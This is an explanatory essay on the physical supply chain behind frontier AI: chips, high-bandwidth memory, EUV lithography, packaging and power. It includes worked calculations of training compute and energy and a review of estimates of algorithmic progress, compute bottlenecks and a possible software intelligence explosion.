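# How AI capabilities depend on chips, materials and energy, and why governance analyses often leave this out

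## What a frontier AI model needs in order to exist

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Producing and running this file takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips depend on a few factories, machines that very few firms can build, refined minerals and a great deal of electricity. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) uses the term "AI supply chain" for the whole process that turns raw materials into AI systems and eventually into electronic waste. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024),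 the standard work on governing AI through its hardware, defines AI governance roughly as the norms, laws, policies and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI.

### From a user's question back to the mine

ChatGPT is a convenient example because Muldoon and colleagues traced its supply chain. When someone types a question, the model processes it in a data centre, a building full of networked computers, and predicts a reply piece by piece. Running a finished model like this is called inference. It takes compute, the calculating work that chips do, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A single reply needs far less compute than making the model, but there are a great many replies, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already used most of the world's AI compute.

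OpenAI had to train the model before anyone could ask it the question. In training, a program repeatedly feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. Developers then refine the model, for instance with feedback from human raters.

Both kinds of work happen in data centres, and the newest of these are enormous. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, and most of the public figures on AI hardware come from it.)

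Accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are chip packages that do the arithmetic for AI models. They perform vast numbers of similar operations in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor handles a few tasks at a time. An accelerator combines a processor die, a small piece of silicon that carries the arithmetic circuits, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the die and delivers data fast enough that the circuits don't sit idle. HBM is the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The data centre also contains ordinary processors, network switches, storage, cooling and power equipment.

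Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates the processor dies and joins them to memory from other firms. Its machines include printing equipment from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Factories and data centres both run on electricity. Marciniak (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that "there is no AI at scale without electricity."

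AI hardware in turn requires refined materials, including silicon, copper, tantalum, tin and gold. According to an Nvidia report cited by Muldoon and colleagues, the company's tantalum, tin and gold came from 259 companies. Power stations and grids also need minerals, whatever fuel the stations use.

Economists use "upstream" to mean closer to the raw material in such a chain and "downstream" to mean closer to the user of the finished product, so a copper refinery is upstream of a data centre and ChatGPT's users are downstream of both. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the chain's stages, defines the direction explicitly because the usual picture of a "stack" leaves it unclear. Data, algorithms and skilled staff are also inputs, though they are much harder to count than chips. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which charts links between organisations,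 traces the chain upstream as far as the people who label training data.

### A worked training run

A rough calculation shows the scale, using illustrative figures that describe no particular model. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100-class accelerators for 100 days, each with a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips in a large cluster lose much of their time to moving data, so assume a utilisation of 40% of the peak rate. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds.

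Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time
= 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6
≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the surrounding equipment and cooling, the cluster draws 140 megawatts (MW) and uses about 336 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over 2,400 hours. A supply of 140 MW would power roughly 110,000 average American homes, based on a conversion that Epoch AI uses elsewhere.

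The 1.4 kW is twice the H100's own maximum of 700 watts because it includes the power used by the equipment around the chip. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network, which gives about 1.27 kW, and then adds cooling and electrical losses. Actual consumption is lower than the ratings. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports a maximum of 8.4 kW for a server with eight H100s that was rated at 10.2 kW. That is 1.05 kW per chip before the building's cooling and electrical losses, so 1.4 kW is a fair average for this generation of chip. A developer would still want a grid connection larger than 140 MW to cover peaks.

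The published estimate closest to the example is for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh, compared with 240 million chip-hours and 336 GWh in the example, and cost $490 million. Its estimate of total compute is higher than the example's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies that each chip did around 40% more useful work per second than the example assumes. The hardware figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI warns are often vague.

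| Model (developer) | Training compute, FLOP | Basis of Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and duration; low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Size of model and dataset; high precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Guesswork from related models; speculative |
| *Illustrative run* | *3.5 × 10^26* | *Assumptions above* |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, duration and company statements; high precision |
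| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | Scaled up from what is known of Grok-3 |

None of these models dates from 2026, because few estimates exist for that year's closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of 62 AI systems, found no training-compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, while all 35 open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, had one. Stanford HAI (2026) reports in its yearly AI Index that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, dataset size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders need these figures for a calculation like the one above. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that developers disclose the least about the models thought to have used the most compute.

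When details of a model's training are missing, Epoch AI estimates the compute used from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a figure for a closed model could easily be double or half the true value. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, even though it estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Larger runs have probably taken place since Grok 4, but nobody outside the companies can say how large they were.

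The calculation also leaves out the compute-heavy experiments that developers run before the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than to final training runs. Developing a frontier model therefore takes more compute, perhaps much more, than the figure in any such table.

### Preconditions, helpful inputs and bottlenecks

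Akimitsu treats an AI capability as an output that a firm produces from inputs, much as a bakery produces bread from flour, labour and heat. An input is a *precondition* of a capability if no known method can produce that capability without it.

What counts as a precondition depends on the capability. Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialised systems perform impressively on far less compute than frontier models use, so AI in general does not require a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Preconditions also depend on the state of knowledge, because a new method can make one unnecessary, and better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Quantity matters too, because a single H100 can carry out every operation in the illustrative run but would take about 27,000 years at the same utilisation. A frontier developer therefore needs a large number of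 accelerators for several months.

Data and compute are necessary but not sufficient. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with amounts of data and compute similar to what others already had. The scarce inputs in that case were people and ideas.

A helpful input makes a capability cheaper, quicker or better, but developers can do without it. Nvidia's B200 accelerator does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released in 2020. A developer with only A100s could in principle still train the same model, but would have to buy more chips and pay for more electricity.

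A bottleneck is something else again, the input that limits total output at a given moment. Suppose, again for illustration, that suppliers can provide enough processor dies for 100,000 accelerators and enough memory for 80,000, and that the data centre has power for 90,000. Then

accelerators running = min(100,000; 80,000; 90,000) = 80,000.

When memory is the bottleneck, adding dies or power does not increase the number of AI chips that can run. If memory supply then rises to enough for 120,000 chips but there is only enough power for 90,000, only 90,000 can run. Dies, memory and power are all necessary, whichever one sets the limit. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, and notes that finished chips would sit in warehouses wherever the grid could not power them.

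An input can be indispensable for years without anyone worrying about it, because it is plentiful. Its price is also a poor guide to its importance. Akimitsu observes that when an input makes up a tiny share of a product's cost, even a steep rise in the input's price barely changes that cost, but a manufacturer who cannot get the input cannot make the product.

### Capability and capacity

So far "capability" has meant what a model can do at all. A model's "capacity" is how many copies of it can run, how fast and at what cost. The weights are a file that costs next to nothing to copy. Sastry and colleagues call models non-rivalrous because one person's use of a copy takes nothing away from anyone else's. Accelerators are rivalrous, since a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another.

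Storing a million copies of a trained model is easy, but running them all at once takes many chips and a lot of power. If each copy occupies one H100-class accelerator, a million copies need a million accelerators and, at 1.4 kW each, 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of power. This is a simplification, because a large model often spreads over several chips, and one set of chips can serve many users together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, and OpenAI itself reported 1.9 GW. Only around half of its compute that year went to inference, for roughly a billion users, so under this assumption a million copies would have needed more chips than OpenAI had for all its customers. A thief who copied the weights would gain the model's capability at once, but could run it only at the scale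 their own chips and power allowed.

In a November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Jason Li found that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. This is partly because inference depends on memory and on the links between chips as well as on arithmetic speed, so FLOP alone are a poor measure of capacity.

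Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use extra compute at inference to work through a problem before answering, so additional chips can improve the answers as well as increase their number.

### The claims about omission and bias

Several writers say that people who analyse AI governance usually overlook these physical requirements. Akimitsu finds scholars and regulators preoccupied with the models, and *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) describes semiconductor supply chains as under-examined in research on AI ethics and governance. A stronger claim is that this omission leads analysts to misjudge the risks of AI and recommend the wrong policies. That claim needs separate evidence, because including a missing fact, even an important one, might not have changed an analyst's conclusion.

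## How far better algorithms can replace more compute

If better algorithms can replace more chips, a chip shortage holds AI back only until someone finds those algorithms. To some extent this already happens. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and matching it in less training time is a different achievement from training a model stronger than any before it. The argument about chips depends on how far better algorithms would advance the strongest models if compute stopped growing, and on whether researchers would keep finding such algorithms.

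### Scaling laws

During training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls as compute grows, along a curve regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, a and b are constants fitted to experiments, and the floor is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured b at 0.093 for a modern language model. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann, using different training text, found a value of 0.154, at which halving the loss above the floor takes only about 90 times the compute. The gap between these results is large,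 but with either value each further improvement requires multiplying compute again, so people in the field measure progress on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts as the same step.

A better method lets a developer reach the same loss with less compute. For example, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind showed that developers should enlarge a model and its training data in equal proportion, whereas researchers at OpenAI had earlier advised spending extra compute mainly on larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer working at 2023 scale who followed the new advice needed 3.7 times less compute for the same result.

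To put ideas and hardware on one scale, researchers multiply them:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this number over time.

### How fast the algorithms improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the standard historical estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the need for compute. They fitted scaling laws that allowed for algorithmic improvement to more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year that is usually rounded to three. Their 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction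 of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Over those years, growth in compute improved models more than better algorithms did.

Newer estimates vary much more. Cunningham and colleagues list two that cover all of model development, not just the first training stage. Parker Whitfill and others estimated 3.5-fold a year in 2025, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated 10-fold in 2026. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relies mainly on a study that tracks the price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. The study removes the part of the price drop that came from cheaper hardware. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes a range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

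| Estimate | What improves | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | First training stage, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from individual innovations | 2.1-fold |
| Price study used by Tadepalli | Running a finished model, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Whitfill and others | Whole of model development | 3.5-fold |
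| Anson Ho | Whole of model development | 10-fold |
| Range quoted by Barnett | Mixed | 3-fold to 60-fold |

Estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of development. Pre-training is the first and traditionally the largest stage, before developers refine the model and teach it to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Estimates limited to pre-training leave out this gain. However, reasoning models use extra compute at inference, so some of this "algorithmic" gain comes from shifting compute from training to inference.

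The data are also poor. Estimates for models since 2024 depend on training-compute figures that the companies no longer publish. Even the older data may mislead, because the developers with the most compute also tend to use the best methods, and a statistical analysis can easily confuse the effects of the two. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might shrink Ho and colleagues' total gain of 22,000-fold by about a factor of ten. The remaining gain would be roughly 2-fold a year, close to what Gundlach and colleagues found with a different method.

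Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same two modern designs, the Transformer and "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Efficiency in this series appears to grow 63% a year when measured against the designs of 2012, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Both numbers are correct. An analyst who projects a historical growth rate forward from today's models has switched from the first baseline to the second.

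### What small models inherit from large ones

Figures towards the top of Barnett's range describe catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some developer has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because the follower can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. These outputs are often better training material than ordinary web text.

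Suppose that a teacher took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, as in the worked training run, and that a student comes close to its performance with a hundredth of that compute. Comparing only the two training runs gives a hundredfold gain in efficiency, which overstates the saving because the student's developer could not have produced the training material without the teacher. Together, the teacher and the first student took 1% more compute than the teacher alone. The saving comes from using the same teacher to train more students. Ten students and one teacher take 3.85 × 10^26 FLOP in total, or about a ninth of the teacher's compute for each student.

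Distillation is therefore a good substitute for compute for developers who are catching up, including Chinese developers under US chip controls, but a much worse one for developers trying to surpass every existing teacher model. Developers of small models can also learn from published training recipes without repeating the failed experiments behind them. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

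Cheaper models that match an earlier model's capability still matter. They spread the capability to many more people, and as Barnett points out, falling training costs erode any rule that applies only above a fixed amount of compute. But these later models aren't evidence that the first model of its kind could have been cheap.

### If the hardware stopped growing

Take Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and let algorithmic efficiency grow threefold. Now freeze the hardware.

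Growth in effective compute, hardware growing: 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year
Growth in effective compute, hardware frozen: 1 × 3 = 3-fold a year
Ratio of speeds in logarithms: ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 0.41

With compute frozen, progress continues at about 41% of its former speed, so an advance that used to take one year takes almost two and a half. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on it whenever its training compute grows by a factor of 2.72. If growth in effective compute has the same effect, scores rise about 18 points in a normal year and about 7 in a year with compute frozen. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 16 points below its later Claude Opus 4.8.

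How much a freeze on compute would slow AI progress depends on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. If they improve 2.1-fold a year, progress would continue at 32% of its former speed, and if they improve 10-fold a year, it would continue at 59%. Developers could also offset some of the slowdown by moving chips from serving customers to training, but only once. On these assumptions, a freeze would slow frontier progress a great deal but not stop it.

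But the calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate after hardware stopped improving. That may not hold, because some algorithmic gains exist only at large scale, and researchers need chips to find new ones.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the first of these. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved little. The big exception was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text strictly in sequence. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level, which takes more compute. Extrapolating the two designs' performance curves gives an advantage of about 77 times at the compute scale of 2017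 and 352 times at that of 2023.

So the Transformer, introduced in 2017, became more useful over the next six years because developers kept using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and the DeepMind correction, both of which help more at larger scale. All other innovations together contributed a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year. For someone training a tiny model with 10^16 FLOP, total algorithmic progress may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of hardware improvements.

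A freeze would leave more than the 9%, because developers would still have an enormous amount of hardware, and a new design as good as the Transformer would deliver its full advantage at that scale straight away. They would lose the automatic growth in the value of methods they already have. How much of the threefold rate comes from this growth is unknown. If losing it cut algorithmic progress to half its logarithmic rate, efficiency would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and overall progress under the freeze would run at 20% of its former speed instead of 41%.

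The reconstruction's 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (individual weights), thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. The experiments also did not test innovations after 2023 or improvements in training data, which some researchers think account for most algorithmic progress. LSTMs might have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them as carefully as Transformers. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gains even when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference between the designs by 25% in either direction, so the general pattern seems more reliable than the individual numbers.

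The scale of training runs also affects which methods researchers discover. A method that helps only in large runs can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test, so a laboratory short of chips may discard it. Cunningham and colleagues offer a counterargument that deserves some weight. Perhaps researchers found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs and had no reason to look for others. Under a lasting limit on compute, they would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change. No frontier developer has operated under such a limit for long, so there is no direct evidence of how well this would work.

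### Substitutes and complements

Whether researchers can make up for missing chips depends on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. In economics, two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one compensates for a shortage of the other, and complements if a shortage of one makes extra amounts of the other nearly useless. Compute and researchers could be either. More researchers might design better experiments and so need to run fewer, or they might just wait in a longer queue for the same accelerators.

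The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a firm that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build it into the standard constant-elasticity formula:

research effort = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

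K is research compute, L is the labour of researchers, human or artificial, and γ sets the relative importance of the two. The formula looks forbidding but what it does is simple. Set γ to one half, hold compute at 1, and increase labour from 1:

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | about 250,000 |
| 1 (borderline) | 10 | 1,000 |
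| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |

More labour can raise research effort without limit if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is above 1. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling that only more compute can raise. At σ = 0, the formula reduces to min(K, L), so effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, compute (K) or labour (L).

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their first specification σ is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and the firms responded by using far more compute per employee.

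Their second specification assumes that frontier researchers need experiments of nearly frontier size, which take more compute as models grow. It replaces raw research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements. Data from the same firms and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one thinks researchers need near-frontier experiments.

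Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's figure for the same company and year implies that research compute was closer to nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not change σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the firms knows whether it did, and Whitfill and Wu concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did not. The first estimate drops to 0.89 with a different method of pricing compute, which would indicate complements rather than substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar.

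In the second specification, the number of near-frontier experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. If a freeze stopped both from growing, that number would stay the same. A freeze would therefore hurt research less than one might expect, as long as firms kept the chips they already had.

### Could AI research accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips?

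The value of σ matters most for a scenario researchers call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and find more efficient algorithms. The same chips can then run more of these systems, which find further improvements faster, and progress keeps accelerating with no new hardware. If this can happen, better algorithms can replace chips far more thoroughly than in the frozen-hardware example.

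Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is above 1, the explosion happens as long as the gains from extra research effort outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, compute limits how much AI labour can contribute. An explosion then requires each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have set it off, which they find fairly implausible.

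Much of the debate has concerned the first case. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, assumed fully automated AI research and asked how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the answer is above one, research accelerates because each gain in efficiency more than offsets the extra effort needed for the next. The published estimates Tadepalli collects fall both above and below one. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4, while Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Work by researchers at or close to Epoch AI gives 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Anson Ho and Whitfill, who produced the language-model figure, titled their article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and the current evidence supports that claim.

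Tadepalli adds a second requirement. AI systems must become more efficient at the research tasks they can already do, and they must also take over new tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't delay progress. He estimates the return on the first at 1.07 and on the second at 3.45, and both must exceed one. When he varies his inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, rightly, because the 95% interval for the first return runs from 0.45 to 2.52. His firmer result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations.

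His model has a large gap when it comes to chips, though, which he acknowledges. It includes the compute that runs AI researchers but assumes that experiments need none. The 49% therefore leaves out the compute bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu worry about, and adding it could only make an explosion harder.

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues try to measure how much AI progress currently speeds up AI research. On their assumptions, self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They use the most generous figure available, from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this comes to about 9% a point. The true average is probably lower, because the survey figure is very likely too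 high. But the effect of each new point seems to be rising, so an average over more than a year may understate the current effect, and the 15% threshold depends on rough estimates of algorithmic progress. The result is evidence against an acceleration already under way, but only weak evidence about whether one will be under way in 2027.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chips running those models can't run experiments at the same time, so automating research shifts demand for hardware at least as much as it reduces it.

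In a small test of how much such researchers get done, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents' first improvements cost little, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly, with each 1% gain in speed costing an estimated $2,500. The agents' results come from a single run on a single task, and newer models may already do better, but this is one of the few published direct measurements of what extra AI labour adds to AI research.

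## Bottlenecks in making AI chips

Amazon, Alphabet and other large technology companies were set to spend more than $730 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Standard's *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. Buyers still could not get enough accelerators, because the factories that make the parts were full and new ones take years to build.

### How a bottleneck limits output

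The scarcest input limits total output, so expanding one step can raise output by less than the capacity added. Suppose that in one year chip factories can make processor dies for 10 million accelerators, memory makers can supply 8 million and packaging plants can assemble 7 million. Packaging limits output to 7 million. If packaging firms expand their capacity by 30%, to 9.1 million, output rises only to 8 million because memory becomes the limit.

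accelerators = min(10 million; 8 million; 9.1 million) = 8 million

Output rises by only 14%, because memory has become the bottleneck and some of the new packaging lines stand idle. Reaching 10 million would take both 43% more packaging and 25% more memory. An analyst therefore can't infer the growth of AI hardware from the expansion of any single step.

Supply figures for AI chips are hard to compare because few companies in the industry count in accelerators. TSMC counts wafers, memory makers count bits and ASML counts machines. The number of accelerators each figure represents depends on the chip's design, which designers can change when one input runs short.

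### From design to finished wafer

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design many of the world's AI accelerators, with Broadcom working mostly for customers such as Google. Designing a chip takes two or three years and relies on software from a few firms, mainly Synopsys and Cadence. A finished design can be used to make any number of chips, so design rarely limits how many are made in a given year. But it ties the customer to one manufacturer, because each factory process has its own design rules. Moving a chip from TSMC to Samsung or Intel means redoing and retesting much of the layout, which can take a year or more.

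Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. The largest suppliers are Shin-Etsu and Sumco, both Japanese. When executives complain of a wafer shortage, they usually mean that there are too few factories to process the discs. A wafer has room for roughly 60 processor dies as large as the H100's. If 50 of them work, making 10 million accelerators with one die each takes 200,000 wafers. A design with two dies, like Nvidia's B200, takes twice as many.

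TSMC processes the wafers for nearly all leading AI chips. Its process labels, such as "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre", identify generations of technology, not the physical size of every feature (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

Lithography machines print the circuit pattern on the wafer with light, and finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres, while newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, which is hard to produce. A nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one heats it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, with mirrors in place of lenses. Even the best mirrors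 reflect only about 70% of it, so after ten reflections about 3% is left (0.7^10).

ASML is the only company that makes these machines, as IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) notes. It spent about two decades developing them, partly with money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC, while its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon dropped out. A newcomer would also have to match ASML's suppliers. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the lasers, and both spent years developing them with ASML. ASML can't expand quickly because its suppliers have to expand too. Buyers typically wait a year or more for a machine.

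In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). These sales affect future chip output more than present output, because chipmakers keep the machines for many years. If chipmakers owned 350 machines and ASML delivered 70 a year, for example, printing capacity would grow by 20% in a year, plus any speed gains from ASML's upgrades to older machines. Processor and memory makers compete for the new machines, and memory firms accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter.

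After lithography marks the pattern, etching machines use reactive gases to cut it into the material below, and deposition machines add new films, some only a few atoms thick. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of this equipment. The factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers, so turning a wafer into finished dies usually takes three or four months. A chipmaker can often get etching and deposition machines sooner than EUV machines, but they run only in a clean room, a hall with almost no dust in its air. Building a new factory with a clean room generally takes two years or more.

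TSMC faces these delays even though it has ample money. It plans to build 13 more factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, according to a report on its October 2026 investor call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The building for its second Arizona factory was already finished and machines were arriving that month, but volume production will start only in the third quarter of 2027. A newly announced 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028.

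Converting existing production lines is usually quicker than building new ones. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC is switching some 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production. This leaves less 5-nanometre capacity, which AI firms also need because Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, use chips from both generations.

### Memory, packaging and testing

High-bandwidth memory starts as DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. The manufacturer grinds the finished DRAM dies thin, runs copper connections vertically through them and stacks eight or twelve on a base die. Only SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. SK hynix has almost half the market, according to an estimate by the Japanese bank Nomura cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

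One bad layer can ruin a whole HBM stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of working, a stack of eight works 85% of the time and a stack of twelve 78%. HBM also takes up more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM, roughly three times as much by a common industry estimate. At that ratio, a manufacturer that moves 20 of every 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM loses 20 wafers' worth of ordinary memory and gets HBM with as many bits as about seven of those wafers would have held.

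That trade has hurt other memory buyers. Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) describes effects on PCs, smartphones and game consoles. Early in 2026 the computer maker HP said that memory made up 35% of the cost of a PC's materials, up from 15–18% a quarter earlier. Ordinary memory then became so profitable that it competed with HBM for wafers. In *美光电话会*, 鲍 (2026) reports Micron's management as saying that a steep rise in HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the gap between the profit margins of HBM and ordinary DRAM. A higher HBM price narrows that gap only if HBM was less profitable, so AI firms were having to outbid phone and PC makers for wafers.

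New memory factories also take a long time to start producing. Micron expects the first wafers from its new sites in mid-2027 and says the sites will need a few more quarters to make much difference to the market. Most of its latest spending increase is for construction, mainly to speed up work on clean rooms that will be ready in late 2028 or later.

Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor. In its version, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), TSMC places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring far finer than a circuit board's, and then mounts the assembly on a substrate. TSMC leads the field, but Taiwan's SPIL and the American firm Amkor do similar work, and Intel sells a rival method called EMIB. Packaging firms have been able to expand faster than makers of leading-edge dies, partly because interposers need less precise lithography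 than processors.

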